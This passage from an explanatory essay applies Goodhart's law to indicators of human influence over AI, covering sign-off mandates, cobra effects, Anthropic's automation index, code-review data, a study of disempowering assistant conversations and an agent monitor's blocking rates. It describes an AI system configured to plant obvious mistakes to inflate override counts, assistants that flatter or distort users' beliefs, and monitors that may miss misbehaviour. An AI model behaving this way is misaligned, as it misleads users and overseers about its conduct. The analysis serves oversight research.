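| Proportional to time, riskiest files reviewed first | 120 | 60 | 8 |
| **Sign-off rate** | **40%** | **100%** | **100%** |

If the first few minutes of reading are the most useful, as in the square-root row, the rule increases human influence. If reviewers need five minutes to understand a file, the rule eliminates their influence. The last row may be the most realistic, because people with limited time usually have some idea of where the problems are. In that case, the rule halves the number of changes by moving attention from risky files to routine ones. The sign-off rate is the same in all four cases, so the regulator can't use it to determine which one she is in. Experiments on mandated review can help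 because they measure what reviewers do with the time they have.

The forecast of 300 changes would come true only if the agency had 10,000 minutes, two and a half times as many as before, and the other 600 files needed changes as often as the first 400. If reviewers had been picking the riskiest files, 10,000 minutes would produce only 150 changes.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of setting an indicator directly, the regulator changes only the metric. The mandate also sets the indicator directly, but it can do more damage because the extra signatures take time away from careful reviews.

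### Influence that the indicator leaves out

Requiring people to sign decisions may also draw effort away from work that doesn't involve signatures. Staff can influence an AI system by questioning how it shortlists cases or by asking for changes to its design, but a sign-off rate doesn't measure either. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 general model of this problem.

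In the model, the state of the world has several valuable features, and the proxy includes only some of them. Each feature uses limited resources. Maximising the proxy therefore drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources left there could have gone to a feature the proxy includes.

In one of Neth's examples, total value is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only x gives x = 4.25 and y = 0. If x is review that ends in a signature and y is all other scrutiny, an agency that starts with 3 of each sees its total fall from 6 to 4.25. An agency that starts with 2 of each sees its total rise from 4 to 4.25, so it is slightly better off even though the other scrutiny has disappeared.

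Neth uses this to criticise Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim that, under a certain mathematical condition, overoptimisation is guaranteed to cause harm. Their theorem shows that maximising a proxy does great harm if the ignored features can fall low enough, but those features may have a floor that prevents this. For human influence, a legal right of appeal might provide such a floor. In another of Neth's examples, the counted feature uses the same resources as the ignored one and is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises the true value. So it matters what the agency was doing before the mandate and how much its uncounted scrutiny was worth.

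### When another party exploits the indicator

In the examples so far, the harm came from the measurer's own choices, except in the one where a manager cut reviews to 30 seconds. If he did so to save money, knowing that the regulator checks only signatures, the failure is adversarial. If the regulator had set the 30-second limit herself, perhaps to clear a backlog, the failure would be causal.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures by whether the regulator offers the other party, the agent, an incentive. If she offers none, they call the failure adversarial misalignment. In this case, the agent has goals that she doesn't know about or isn't wary enough of, and it acts knowing that she will select on her metric. If she does offer an incentive, they call the failure a "cobra effect".

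#### The Campbell's law model

Manheim and Garrabrant's model of misalignment, which they name after Campbell's law, has two equations:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

For example, each state could be a possible design for a firm's review process. G_R is the influence a design leaves to human reviewers, M_R is the sign-off rate it produces, and X is the amount by which the rate overstates influence. G_A is the money the design saves the firm compared with an average design. The firm ranks designs by M_A, which is the saving (G_A) multiplied by the overstatement (X).

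Multiplying the two looks like an odd choice, but a small example explains it. Suppose there are four designs that leave reviewers equal influence.

| Design | Overstatement, X | Saving, G_A | Firm's metric, M_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The firm proposes the designs with the highest M_A, which are A and D. A saves money and D costs money, so an auditor who studied the proposals would see no sign that the firm favours cheap designs. The regulator then approves A because it has the higher sign-off rate. A overstates influence and saves the firm money, so by selecting on the sign-off rate she has also selected for the firm's goal.

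A real firm could simply have proposed A. The model shows that an agent's metric can be a useless guide to its goal until the regulator acts, and a good one afterward. Manheim and Garrabrant say that if X is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the correlation between G_A and M_A is zero across all states and becomes positive among the states the regulator selects. The first part holds only if μ is zero. If G_A and X are independent, then

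Cov(G_A, M_A) = E[G_A² X] − E[G_A] E[G_A X] = E[X] × Var(G_A)

This correlation is zero when the average overstatement is zero. If X instead has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and savings average zero, the correlation is already 0.71 before the regulator selects anything. Sign-off rates probably overstate influence on average, so a firm that ranked designs this way would tend to favour cheap ones from the start.

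The formula also explains the effect of selection. Designs with high sign-off rates tend to have a positive X, so E[X] is positive among those the regulator approves. The stricter the regulator, the more closely the firm's metric tracks its savings. Suppose G_R, G_A and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between the metric and the savings is then zero across all designs, 0.56 among the half with the highest sign-off rates, 0.85 among the top tenth and 0.93 among the top hundredth.

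#### Cobra effects

The cobra effect takes its name from a story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the history with some caution. In their model, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goals. The agent then changes something else that affects the metric, which the regulator had ignored because she hadn't observed it or because it had never varied.

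Producing bad recommendations for people to override would be the human-influence equivalent of breeding cobras. Suppose a regulator pays the agency $20 for every AI recommendation that a reviewer changes, and a minute of review costs $1. In the proportional model, a minute of reading has a 3% chance of producing a change, which is worth $0.60, so careful review loses money. But the agency could configure its AI system to put an obvious mistake in each file. If a reviewer can spot and correct it in 30 seconds, the agency spends $0.50 to earn $20. Raising the payment above about $33 would make careful review profitable, but planting mistakes would still be far more profitable. The override rate would rise sharply, but reviewers would have no more say than before over the difficult parts of any decision.

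Paying for signatures would fail for a different reason. The agency would earn the same for a 30-second review as for a ten-minute one, so a larger payment would give it no reason to spend longer on each file.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent responds to an incentive by selecting rather than by changing causes. A hospital group that earns a bonus for high sign-off rates could send more patients to the sites that report the highest rates. No site has changed its review process, but the group is selecting on noise, or pushing some sites to workloads at which the rate measures something different.

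#### Other patterns of gaming

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes three forms of gaming that researchers identified in Soviet production targets. Ratchet effects occur when managers avoid exceeding a target by much, in case the authorities raise it the next year. A company that could let people make 60% of its major decisions might stop at 52% for this reason, so the indicator would understate the influence people could have. Threshold effects make results cluster around the target. If regulators certify firms with sign-off rates of at least 90%, a firm at 97% may let its rate drop to 91%. Output distortion means hitting the target by sacrificing important things that nobody measures, as in Neth's model.

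These patterns don't fit neatly into Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. In particular, the ratchet involves holding an indicator down, whereas their models are about agents and regulators who push it up.

### Telling gaming from real improvement

A firm can respond to an indicator without exploiting it. It might hire more reviewers and give them more time, which is presumably what the regulator wanted. Research on "strategic classification", which studies how people respond to the rules that classify them, has produced formal ways to distinguish this kind of response from exploitation.

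*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a finding that students do better at school if their parents own more books. If a school admitted students on that basis, parents could buy books and leave them unread. The paper models this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and Contestant then decides whether to change the features that the rule uses. Acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

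Suppose a regulator wants to certify firms where people genuinely review at least 50 of every 100 decisions, but she can see only signatures. Certification is worth 2 units to a firm, and each fake signature costs 0.1. If she sets the pass mark at 50, any firm with more than 30 genuine reviews will buy enough signatures to pass. She can certify exactly the right firms by raising the mark to 69. A firm with 50 genuine reviews will then buy the 19 fake signatures it needs for 1.9 units, while a firm with 49 would have to spend 2 and so gains nothing by buying them.

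However, every firm with between 50 and 68 genuine reviews has to buy fake signatures to get a certificate it already deserves. The method also fails if faking costs too little. If a bulk-approval button reduces the cost to 0.01 per signature, a firm with no genuine reviews can reach 100 signatures for 1 unit, so no pass mark separates the firms.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the expense or effort of gaming it has a fairly simple structure, such as the price of extra books, but proved that the general problem is computationally hard. In a test on review spam from a Brazilian social network, their approach outperformed a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their model of how hard gaming was for spammers was inaccurate. They do not consider secrecy a robust alternative, because information about a rule can leak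 and outsiders can often infer the rule from who passes.

In this game, Jury wants to classify people by their original features, so any change to those features is a nuisance. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that this assumes true outcomes stay the same when people change their features, and it relaxes that assumption. This matters for human influence because the regulator usually wants to change what firms do as well as find the best ones.

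Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement from a rule as

I(f) = average true outcome after people respond to rule f − average true outcome before

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. The paper's running example is a company that prefers software engineers who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more will improve. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise an applicant's score without raising her skill.

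If the outcome is changed decisions, the improvement from the sign-off mandate is zero in the proportional model and negative when reviewers had been choosing the riskiest files. By Miller and colleagues' definition, the mandate encourages gaming even if every firm obeys in good faith, because the definition depends on a response's effect, not on anyone's motive. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the same failure causal, because it comes from the regulator's rule.

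Miller and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that a regulator should reward only things that cause influence. Adapted to human influence, their model has three variables. The time that reviewers have to read affects their influence, which affects the number of written objections on file. The regulator rewards only objections, which have no effect on influence. The firm's response depends on whether it is cheaper to increase reading time and objections together or separately. The number C₁₂ below measures this interaction, and the other costs follow from Miller and colleagues' example, with one of them set to 1.

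| Cost interaction, C₁₂ | Change in reading time | Change in written objections | Change in influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, cheaper together | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 0, no interaction | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| +0.5, each makes the other more expensive | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

The first row might apply to objections that have to cite specific facts in the file, which are easier to write after reading it. The last row is closer to the sign-off mandate, where time spent signing leaves less time for reading. A regulator therefore needs to know how much effort it takes to fake an indicator, as well as what causes it.

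Miller and colleagues also prove that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure could always find an incentive that improves a chosen outcome, if one exists. Suppose also that two variables, such as signatures and influence, are directly linked, and that firms can freely change signatures but nothing else. If the procedure finds an incentive that improves influence, signatures must affect influence; if it finds none, the reverse must be true. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every causal link, which is generally impossible from observational data alone. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect, which holds in many standard models but not all. A regulator with sign-off rates and good estimates of influence from 200 hospitals could therefore find a strong correlation and still not know whether a mandate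 would work.

Gaming can also be a form of influence. Miller and colleagues cite work by Burrell and others, who argue that people may legitimately game a decision rule to gain some control over it. Suppose warehouse workers learn which entries lead a scheduling algorithm to give them manageable shifts. Their employer might call this gaming, and it makes the data less accurate, but the workers have more say over their schedules than colleagues who fill in the form honestly. Anyone measuring people's influence should hesitate before treating all such behaviour as error.

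### Disputes over the taxonomy

Regressional failure fits Goodhart's original sentence poorly, because no regularity has to collapse. Among the 1,000 firms with normal noise, the same formula predicts influence for the top firm and for an average one. One could therefore reserve Goodhart's name for losses beyond those expected from an imperfect measure. Garrabrant accepts much of this in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, where he calls the regressional type by far the most benign and says that the measurer should still choose the option with the highest proxy value. He and Manheim nevertheless regard it as the most fundamental type, because it affects every inexact metric. A regulator has to correct for the noise whatever the failure is called.

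A similar objection to extremal failure is that extrapolating beyond one's data is an ordinary error, not a case of Goodhart's law. Garrabrant answers that it counts as Goodhart's law when the proxy is extreme because somebody has been optimising for it. This excludes cases where the proxy drifts to an extreme on its own.

Garrabrant also calls adversarial failure the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. Davies disagrees in *goodhart as epistemologist*. He reads Goodhart as concerned with policies based on proxies for the internal states of complex systems, which nobody can observe directly, and sees gaming as a much more general problem. He concludes that targets should be the thing people care about, as when health officials count smallpox infections to see whether they are eliminating smallpox, or central banks target inflation itself. That advice is hard to follow for human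 influence, which has no equivalent of a case count.

The adversarial category attracts the most criticism, both because it is much broader than the others and because it depends on who acts. Manheim has acknowledged that the category is less clear than the rest, and has argued that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures that result from misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, it makes sense to record the mechanism and the actor separately, as in these examples:

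| What happens | The measurer does it | Another party does it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting on noise | A regulator names the ten highest-scoring hospitals as models | A hospital group submits only its highest-scoring sites for inspection |
| Changing a shared cause | A regulator caps every doctor's caseload | A hospital cuts caseloads only during the weeks it expects an audit |
| Changing an intermediary | A city pays residents to attend hearings | A developer pays supporters to attend |
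| Setting the indicator directly | A regulator makes signatures compulsory | A firm installs a bulk-approval button |

Recording both would give a regulator more information than the label "adversarial" does, but she would still need to know whether the other party had a goal of its own. Pace, in *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, had this difficulty when he applied the four types to agreement as a proxy for good reasoning. People agree more with someone who has power over them, whether or not they mean to deceive him. Pace classified this as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and remained unsure. An executive who judges her influence over an AI system by how often its recommendations match her views has the same problem. A high rate of agreement could arise because her instructions shaped the recommendations or because the system's training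 rewarded agreement.

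## Observed data: indicators that mislead although nobody games them

Adoption figures can mislead even when everyone acts in good faith, because they don't separate uses of AI that give people more influence from uses that take it away. For example, a researcher who reads the result of every experiment she hands to an AI system has the same adoption figure as one who approves every result without reading it.

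### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, presents a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its AI system, Claude. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which divided a frontier AI company's research into over sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", and at level 5 it works with no human in the loop.

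Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached level 5.

Anthropic defines "leads" as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a human supervises, corrects the course of the work and approves the outputs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that this doesn't require the human to understand the work, so both researchers above could receive the same rating. The 26% could also consist of routine debugging or include decisions about what to research next, which would matter far more for human influence.

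So far the index is only a weak proxy for human influence, and no Goodhart effect has occurred. Anthropic offers it as a measure of automation and reports separately on how well it oversees its AI agents. If a regulator ranked laboratories by the index and assumed that people have the most influence at those with the lowest scores, the failure would be regressional, because differences in how carefully staff direct the AI would add noise to the ranking. If she learned what a score means when it was around 26% and applied the same interpretation at 80%, when staff may have far more output than they can check, the failure would be closer to extremal. Research headcount has a similar weakness, since it could stay high until the last human bottleneck disappears.

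Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems generate extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. Raters who rely on records may therefore give AI too much credit. A researcher who decides over lunch to abandon a line of work may leave no record. Averaging over more tasks wouldn't remove this error, because the error pushes every rating in the same direction.

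The February figure limits how many ordinary tasks the raters can have mislabelled at that time. If they had wrongly labelled much more than 1% of those tasks as led by Claude, the February total would have exceeded 1% even if Claude had led nothing. Careless labelling of ordinary work is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise. Mistakes at the boundary between levels 3 and 4 are a bigger concern, since roughly two-thirds of the work in August was at level 3. If 90% of the work was truly at level 3 or above, and the raters promoted one in ten level 3 tasks to level 4 but made no other errors, the true share led by Claude would be 19%.

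A company that rates itself has an obvious conflict of interest, but it isn't clear which way that would bias the figure here. Anthropic could use a high figure to advertise Claude's abilities or a low one to reassure people who worry about losing control. Calling the failure adversarial would require evidence that Anthropic chose its raters or records to move the figure.

Outside investigators can look at influence more directly. The safety research organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research process. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from them using AI as an assistant. This is stronger evidence about influence than the 26%, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at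 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A researcher could be that productive because she can now test all her own ideas, or because she now approves work she would once have done herself.

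### Comments on code in open-source projects

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's reviews are private, but Bodkin and colleagues used public reviews from open-source projects to study whether reviewers were keeping up.

The study examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that other developers can review before someone merges them. It covered 224 organisations and 2,135 code repositories, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. It compared the first quarter of 2024, when the methods for detecting AI use found none, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end of that period, 17% of pull requests had traceable AI use. This figure is a minimum, because developers can use AI without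 leaving a trace.

Bodkin and colleagues analysed "fleet operators" separately. These are the 42 accounts that had at least 300 pull requests merged in at least one quarter, a volume that suggests they submit changes through automated tools. The review rate in the table is the share of merged pull requests that a human other than the author formally reviewed.

| Measure | Early 2024 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
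|---|---|---|
| Review rate, no detected AI use | About 80% | About 80% |
| Review rate, detected AI use | None detected | Typically 8.1 points lower |
| Review rate, fleet operators | About 50% | Fell below 30% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, no detected AI use | 100 (base) | 46 by June 2026 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, detected AI use | 100 (same base) | 36 by June 2026 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, but the review rate for ordinary pull requests changed little, so a measurer who looked only at that rate would have missed the drop. Like a sign-off rate, the review rate doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code.

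Reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, but spreading them over far more code. Among regular contributors with evidence of AI use, the median amount of code submitted rose by 202%, to about three times its earlier level. With 36% as many comments per line, that comes to about 9% more comments in total. This estimate is rough because it combines a median for one group of contributors with a pooled rate for all reviewed changes. Reviewers might still have the same influence over the parts they discuss, while a growing share of the code goes in without any human objection or suggestion.

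The number of lines is also a poor measure of how much there is to review. If an AI system writes 300 lines where a person would have written 100, and the reviewer leaves three comments either way, her rate drops from 30 comments per 1,000 lines to 10, even though she may have understood the change equally well.

Comment counts also leave out a good deal of human influence. Only 20% to 26% of pull requests from ordinary contributors had any inline comments, and some reviewers who left none had presumably read the code and agreed with it. A developer might spend an hour correcting an AI agent before she opens the pull request, and none of that work would appear in the review. Counting comments also gives one that prevents a serious fault the same weight as one about a variable's name.

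Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that neither declining nor stable metrics prove how well people understand their work. They suggest also measuring how precisely people specify tasks, how much they question the AI agent and how long they inspect its output. Most of these metrics would need a company's internal transcripts, and nobody has piloted them. To test understanding directly, they propose comprehension audits, in which staff explain their work to an auditor.

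The gap of 8.1 points between AI-assisted and other pull requests needs similar care. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted contributors instead of pooling all pull requests, the gap disappeared. The following invented figures show how that can happen:

| Contributor | AI-assisted pull requests | Other pull requests | Review rate for both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 70% |
| B | 10 | 90 | 90% |
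| Pooled review rate | 72% | 88% | |

Neither contributor's AI-assisted work gets less review than their other work. The pooled gap of 16 points arises because A uses more AI and A's work generally gets less review. If a project banned AI assistance to close that gap, the review rate for A's pull requests would still be 70%. Such a ban would be a causal Goodhart failure, although the table alone involves no intervention.

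The stable review rate fits extremal Goodhart, except that the new conditions arose through drift rather than selection. In early 2024, a formal review came with a certain number of comments per line. By 2026, the volume of code had grown far beyond the range in which anyone had observed that relationship. Choosing the projects with the most comments per line would also cause a regressional failure, since those projects may just have short changes or talkative reviewers.

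### Conversations that users like

Every conversation with an AI assistant counts as adoption, whatever happens in it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish among such conversations by analysing 1.5 million from Claude's consumer service. An automated tool rated them so that the researchers did not have to read private messages.

They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't match her values. A person who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS isn't disempowered in this sense, although she has lost a skill. Deferring to somebody else isn't necessarily disempowering either.

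A transcript seldom shows what users really value or what they did next, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation had this potential if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were persecuting them, called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote complete romantic messages that a user appeared to send word for word. The study found evidence of actual disempowerment in a few cases, including some in which users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted them as inauthentic.

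Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common form, severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which may make disempowerment more likely, appeared in about one in 300. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness than in technical ones, so an average across all of a company's conversations could hide most of the problem.

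In a separate set of conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, on which users had submitted feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why. Different users may have started giving feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more and brought it more personal problems. Either could raise the share without any change in how Claude treats a given user.

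Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than the baseline rate. The topic of conversation could explain part of the difference, if people who ask for personal help are more likely to give a thumbs-up. On a set of artificial prompts, a preference model, which predicts the responses people would prefer, sometimes rated the more disempowering response higher, even though its developers had trained it to rate helpful, honest and harmless answers highly.

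User approval is therefore a risky indicator of whether an assistant leaves people in charge of their decisions, even though users give their honest opinions. If a company compares versions of its assistant and keeps the one with the most thumbs-up, it may select for flattery or for complete scripts. This is a regressional selection failure in which the errors depend on the goal, because approval overstates users' influence most where that influence is low. If the company instead trains the assistant to earn more thumbs-up, it is intervening, and the failure becomes causal.

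Sharma and colleagues suggest another reading, that people may have a robust desire to defer. A user who knowingly leaves a decision to Claude, and would later endorse doing so, hasn't obviously lost anything she wanted to keep. The approval data don't distinguish her from a user who will come to regret it.

### When the thing being counted is rare

Counting rare events creates a version of the regressional problem. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is seriously disempowering, and an automated detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. These error rates are illustrative.

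Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are disempowering and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. Of the 1,089 flags, 90 are correct, or about 8%. Someone who counted every flag as a disempowering conversation would overestimate the problem about elevenfold. Someone who read a random sample of the flagged conversations would find mostly harmless ones and might conclude that there was no problem.

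Trends are even easier to misread:

| Scenario, per 100,000 conversations | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 8% |
| Disempowering conversations double | 180 | 998 | 1,178 | 15% |
| False-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.5% | 90 | 1,499 | 1,589 | 6% |

When the real problem doubles, the number of flags rises by only 8%. But flags rise by 46% when the problem stays the same and the detector wrongly flags a slightly larger share of harmless conversations. This could happen if users start discussing a harmless topic that the detector tends to flag.

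An analyst who knew the error rates exactly could correct for them. But if she believed the false-alarm rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, she would estimate 2.1 disempowering conversations per 1,000, about twice the true number.

The real classifier in *Who's in Charge?* must have raised far fewer false alarms than this detector. If the published rates are raw shares of flagged conversations, false alarms of the most common severe kind can't have affected more than about one conversation in 1,000. But if the true prevalence and the false-alarm rate were both one in 2,000, and the classifier caught 90% of real cases, slightly more than half of its flags would still be wrong.

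Anthropic faces a similar problem when it monitors its own AI agents. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The rate could be that low because the agents rarely misbehave or because the monitor misses most misbehaviour. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and humans review about 50 of the highest-priority cases. If staff time limits how many cases they can review, that number could stay near 50 even if misbehaviour doubled.

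A second review can remove most of the false flags if its errors are independent of the first detector's. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 1,089 flags, it would keep 81 of the correct ones and about 10 of the false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if both detectors misclassify the same sort of joke, the second will confirm many of the first one's mistakes.

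### Agreement between policy and public opinion

A natural indicator of people's influence over government, how often it does what most of them want, can mislead because people can get the policies they want without affecting the decision.

Suppose a government considers 100 proposals and always follows the opinion of affluent citizens, who agree with middle-income citizens on 80 of them. Its decisions then match middle-income opinion 80% of the time, even though it would have made the same decisions if every middle-income citizen had held the opposite view.

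The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined this possibility in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared public preferences, drawn from 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002, with what the government did. Considered alone, the preferences of average citizens predicted policy. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of affluent citizens and the positions of organised interest groups, average citizens had almost no independent effect. When average citizens got what they wanted, it was largely because more influential groups wanted it too.

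Peter Enns replied in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that differences in support between middle-income and affluent citizens matter less than they appear to, because the two groups tend to rank policies in a similar order. For example, three proposals might have the support of 70%, 50% and 30% of middle-income citizens, and of 60%, 40% and 20% of affluent ones. The groups differ by ten points on each, but a government with room for only one proposal will choose the same one whichever group it follows. Enns found that policy ended up about where it would have been if policymakers had represented the middle and ignored the affluent.

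This is a good reply to the claim that ordinary Americans usually lose out. It helps less with measuring influence, because a government that followed only the affluent would often produce the same policies. The more the groups agree, the less we can learn from past decisions about whose views mattered.

Agreement can also arise from a shared cause. A recession might turn both voters and ministers in favour of public spending, without either group affecting the other. If an international body then ranks countries by agreement and holds up the top ones as models, the failure is regressional, because the shared cause adds variation to the indicator that is unrelated to influence and so acts as noise. Although the mistake is about what causes what, it isn't a causal Goodhart failure, because the body has only ranked countries and hasn't intervened in anything.

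The failure becomes causal if the measurer acts on the mistake. A government that wants to increase its citizens' influence might run a publicity campaign that persuades them to support its existing plans. Agreement between public opinion and policy would rise, but citizens would have no more effect on the plans than before. If the government ran the campaign to improve its place in somebody else's ranking, the failure would be adversarial.

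AI could become a powerful shared cause. An example from Sharma and colleagues concerns a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe that the area is degraded scrubland when it actually contains endangered species. Now suppose that thousands of residents ask the same assistant and come to support the development, and that the local council approves it. At least three arrangements could produce this agreement:

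| What AI does | Agreement | If residents changed their minds for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes residents' opinions, which the council follows | High | The decision would change |
| Shapes residents' opinions and separately advises the council | High | The decision would stay the same |
| Helps the council persuade residents after it has decided | High | The decision would stay the same |

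The second arrangement is the shared-cause problem again, and it can arise without anyone intending it. Residents and councillors might use the same assistant because it is popular. Sharma and colleagues note that members of the UK's House of Commons already appear to use AI to help write speeches. The third arrangement is an intervention, and its Goodhart effect may be causal or adversarial, depending on who is measuring agreement and why the council acts.

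In the first case, which is the most awkward, the decision depends on what residents want, so they have influence over it. But under the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, they are situationally disempowered because they hold a false belief about the forest. A council could respond perfectly to public opinion while an AI system largely determined that opinion. An indicator of agreement would be high, and so would a better indicator of whether policy responds to opinion. To notice the problem, anyone measuring influence would also have to find out how people formed their views.

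### What observational series cannot establish

Influence depends on what would have happened if people had judged differently, which none of these series records. Suppose reviewers at an agency have overridden 5% of AI recommendations every month for ten years. They may have read every file and rejected the few bad recommendations, or they may have rejected a few at random to look busy. A chart of the override rate would look the same in both cases.

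An accident can sometimes distinguish careful reviewers from those who override an AI system's recommendations at random. If a faulty software update made the recommendations much worse in March, careful reviewers would override more of them, while the others would still override about 5%. A sudden reversal of public opinion can similarly test whether a government responds to voters, but this evidence is weaker because a scandal that changed voters' minds may also have changed ministers' minds directly.

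A data series also cannot prove that nobody is gaming it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that open-source contributors may have incentives to hide their use of AI. If traceable AI use fell next year, developers might be using less AI or hiding more of their use. The classifications above assume good faith because it is enough to explain the gaps, but that is not evidence that everyone acted in good faith.

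Past data also cover only conditions that have already occurred. Anthropic's index has reached 26%, so nobody can use it to check how much influence the company's researchers would keep at 90%.

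## Experiments: what happens when human review is required or rewarded

An experimenter can give two groups of reviewers the same cases with different AI advice and see whether their decisions differ, a comparison that records from real organisations lack. If both groups decide the same way, the reviewers are probably using their own judgement. If the decisions follow the advice, adding a reviewer may raise the sign-off rate from zero to 100% while adding much less human influence than that increase suggests.

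### Three outcomes behind an override rate

Researchers can measure how often reviewers override the AI system, whether their overrides are right, and whether the final decision follows the reviewer's own judgement. Suppose three reviewers each check 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which ten are wrong. Each reviewer writes down her own answer before seeing the AI system's, and each overrides ten recommendations.

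| Reviewer | First answers that differed from the AI's | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Disagreements she kept | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 9 | 25% | 98 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100% | 82 |

All three have an override rate of 10%. A and C have about the same influence, since their own answers prevail every time, but C's influence makes the decisions worse. B switched to the AI system's answer in 30 cases, which was wise because at least 30 of her first answers were wrong. Her first answers don't show whether the AI system's reasons convinced her, in which case the decisions still follow her considered view, or whether she just assumed that it knew better, in which case they follow the AI system.

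Published studies often merge these outcomes. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, used how often participants agreed with the AI system to measure automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. By that measure, all three reviewers in the table would score 90%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted only cases in which people followed incorrect advice. The rate was 9.0% for members of the US public and 3.9% for cadets at the West Point military academy.

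Counting the wrong recommendations each person accepted is more informative than measuring agreement. But this count would make C, who accepted nine out of ten, look the most biased of the three, even though she never gave up a view of her own. Recording when people switch answers, as the West Point study also did, helps avoid that mistake.

Outside the laboratory, even the second outcome can be hard to measure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a person overseeing a hiring system under the EU's AI Act. She has to consider both the provider's statistical measure of fairness and discrimination law, which courts have mostly applied by context and intuition. Without an agreed right answer, it is difficult to establish whether the AI system unduly influenced her decision.

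### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a simulated flying experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computerised aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

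Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

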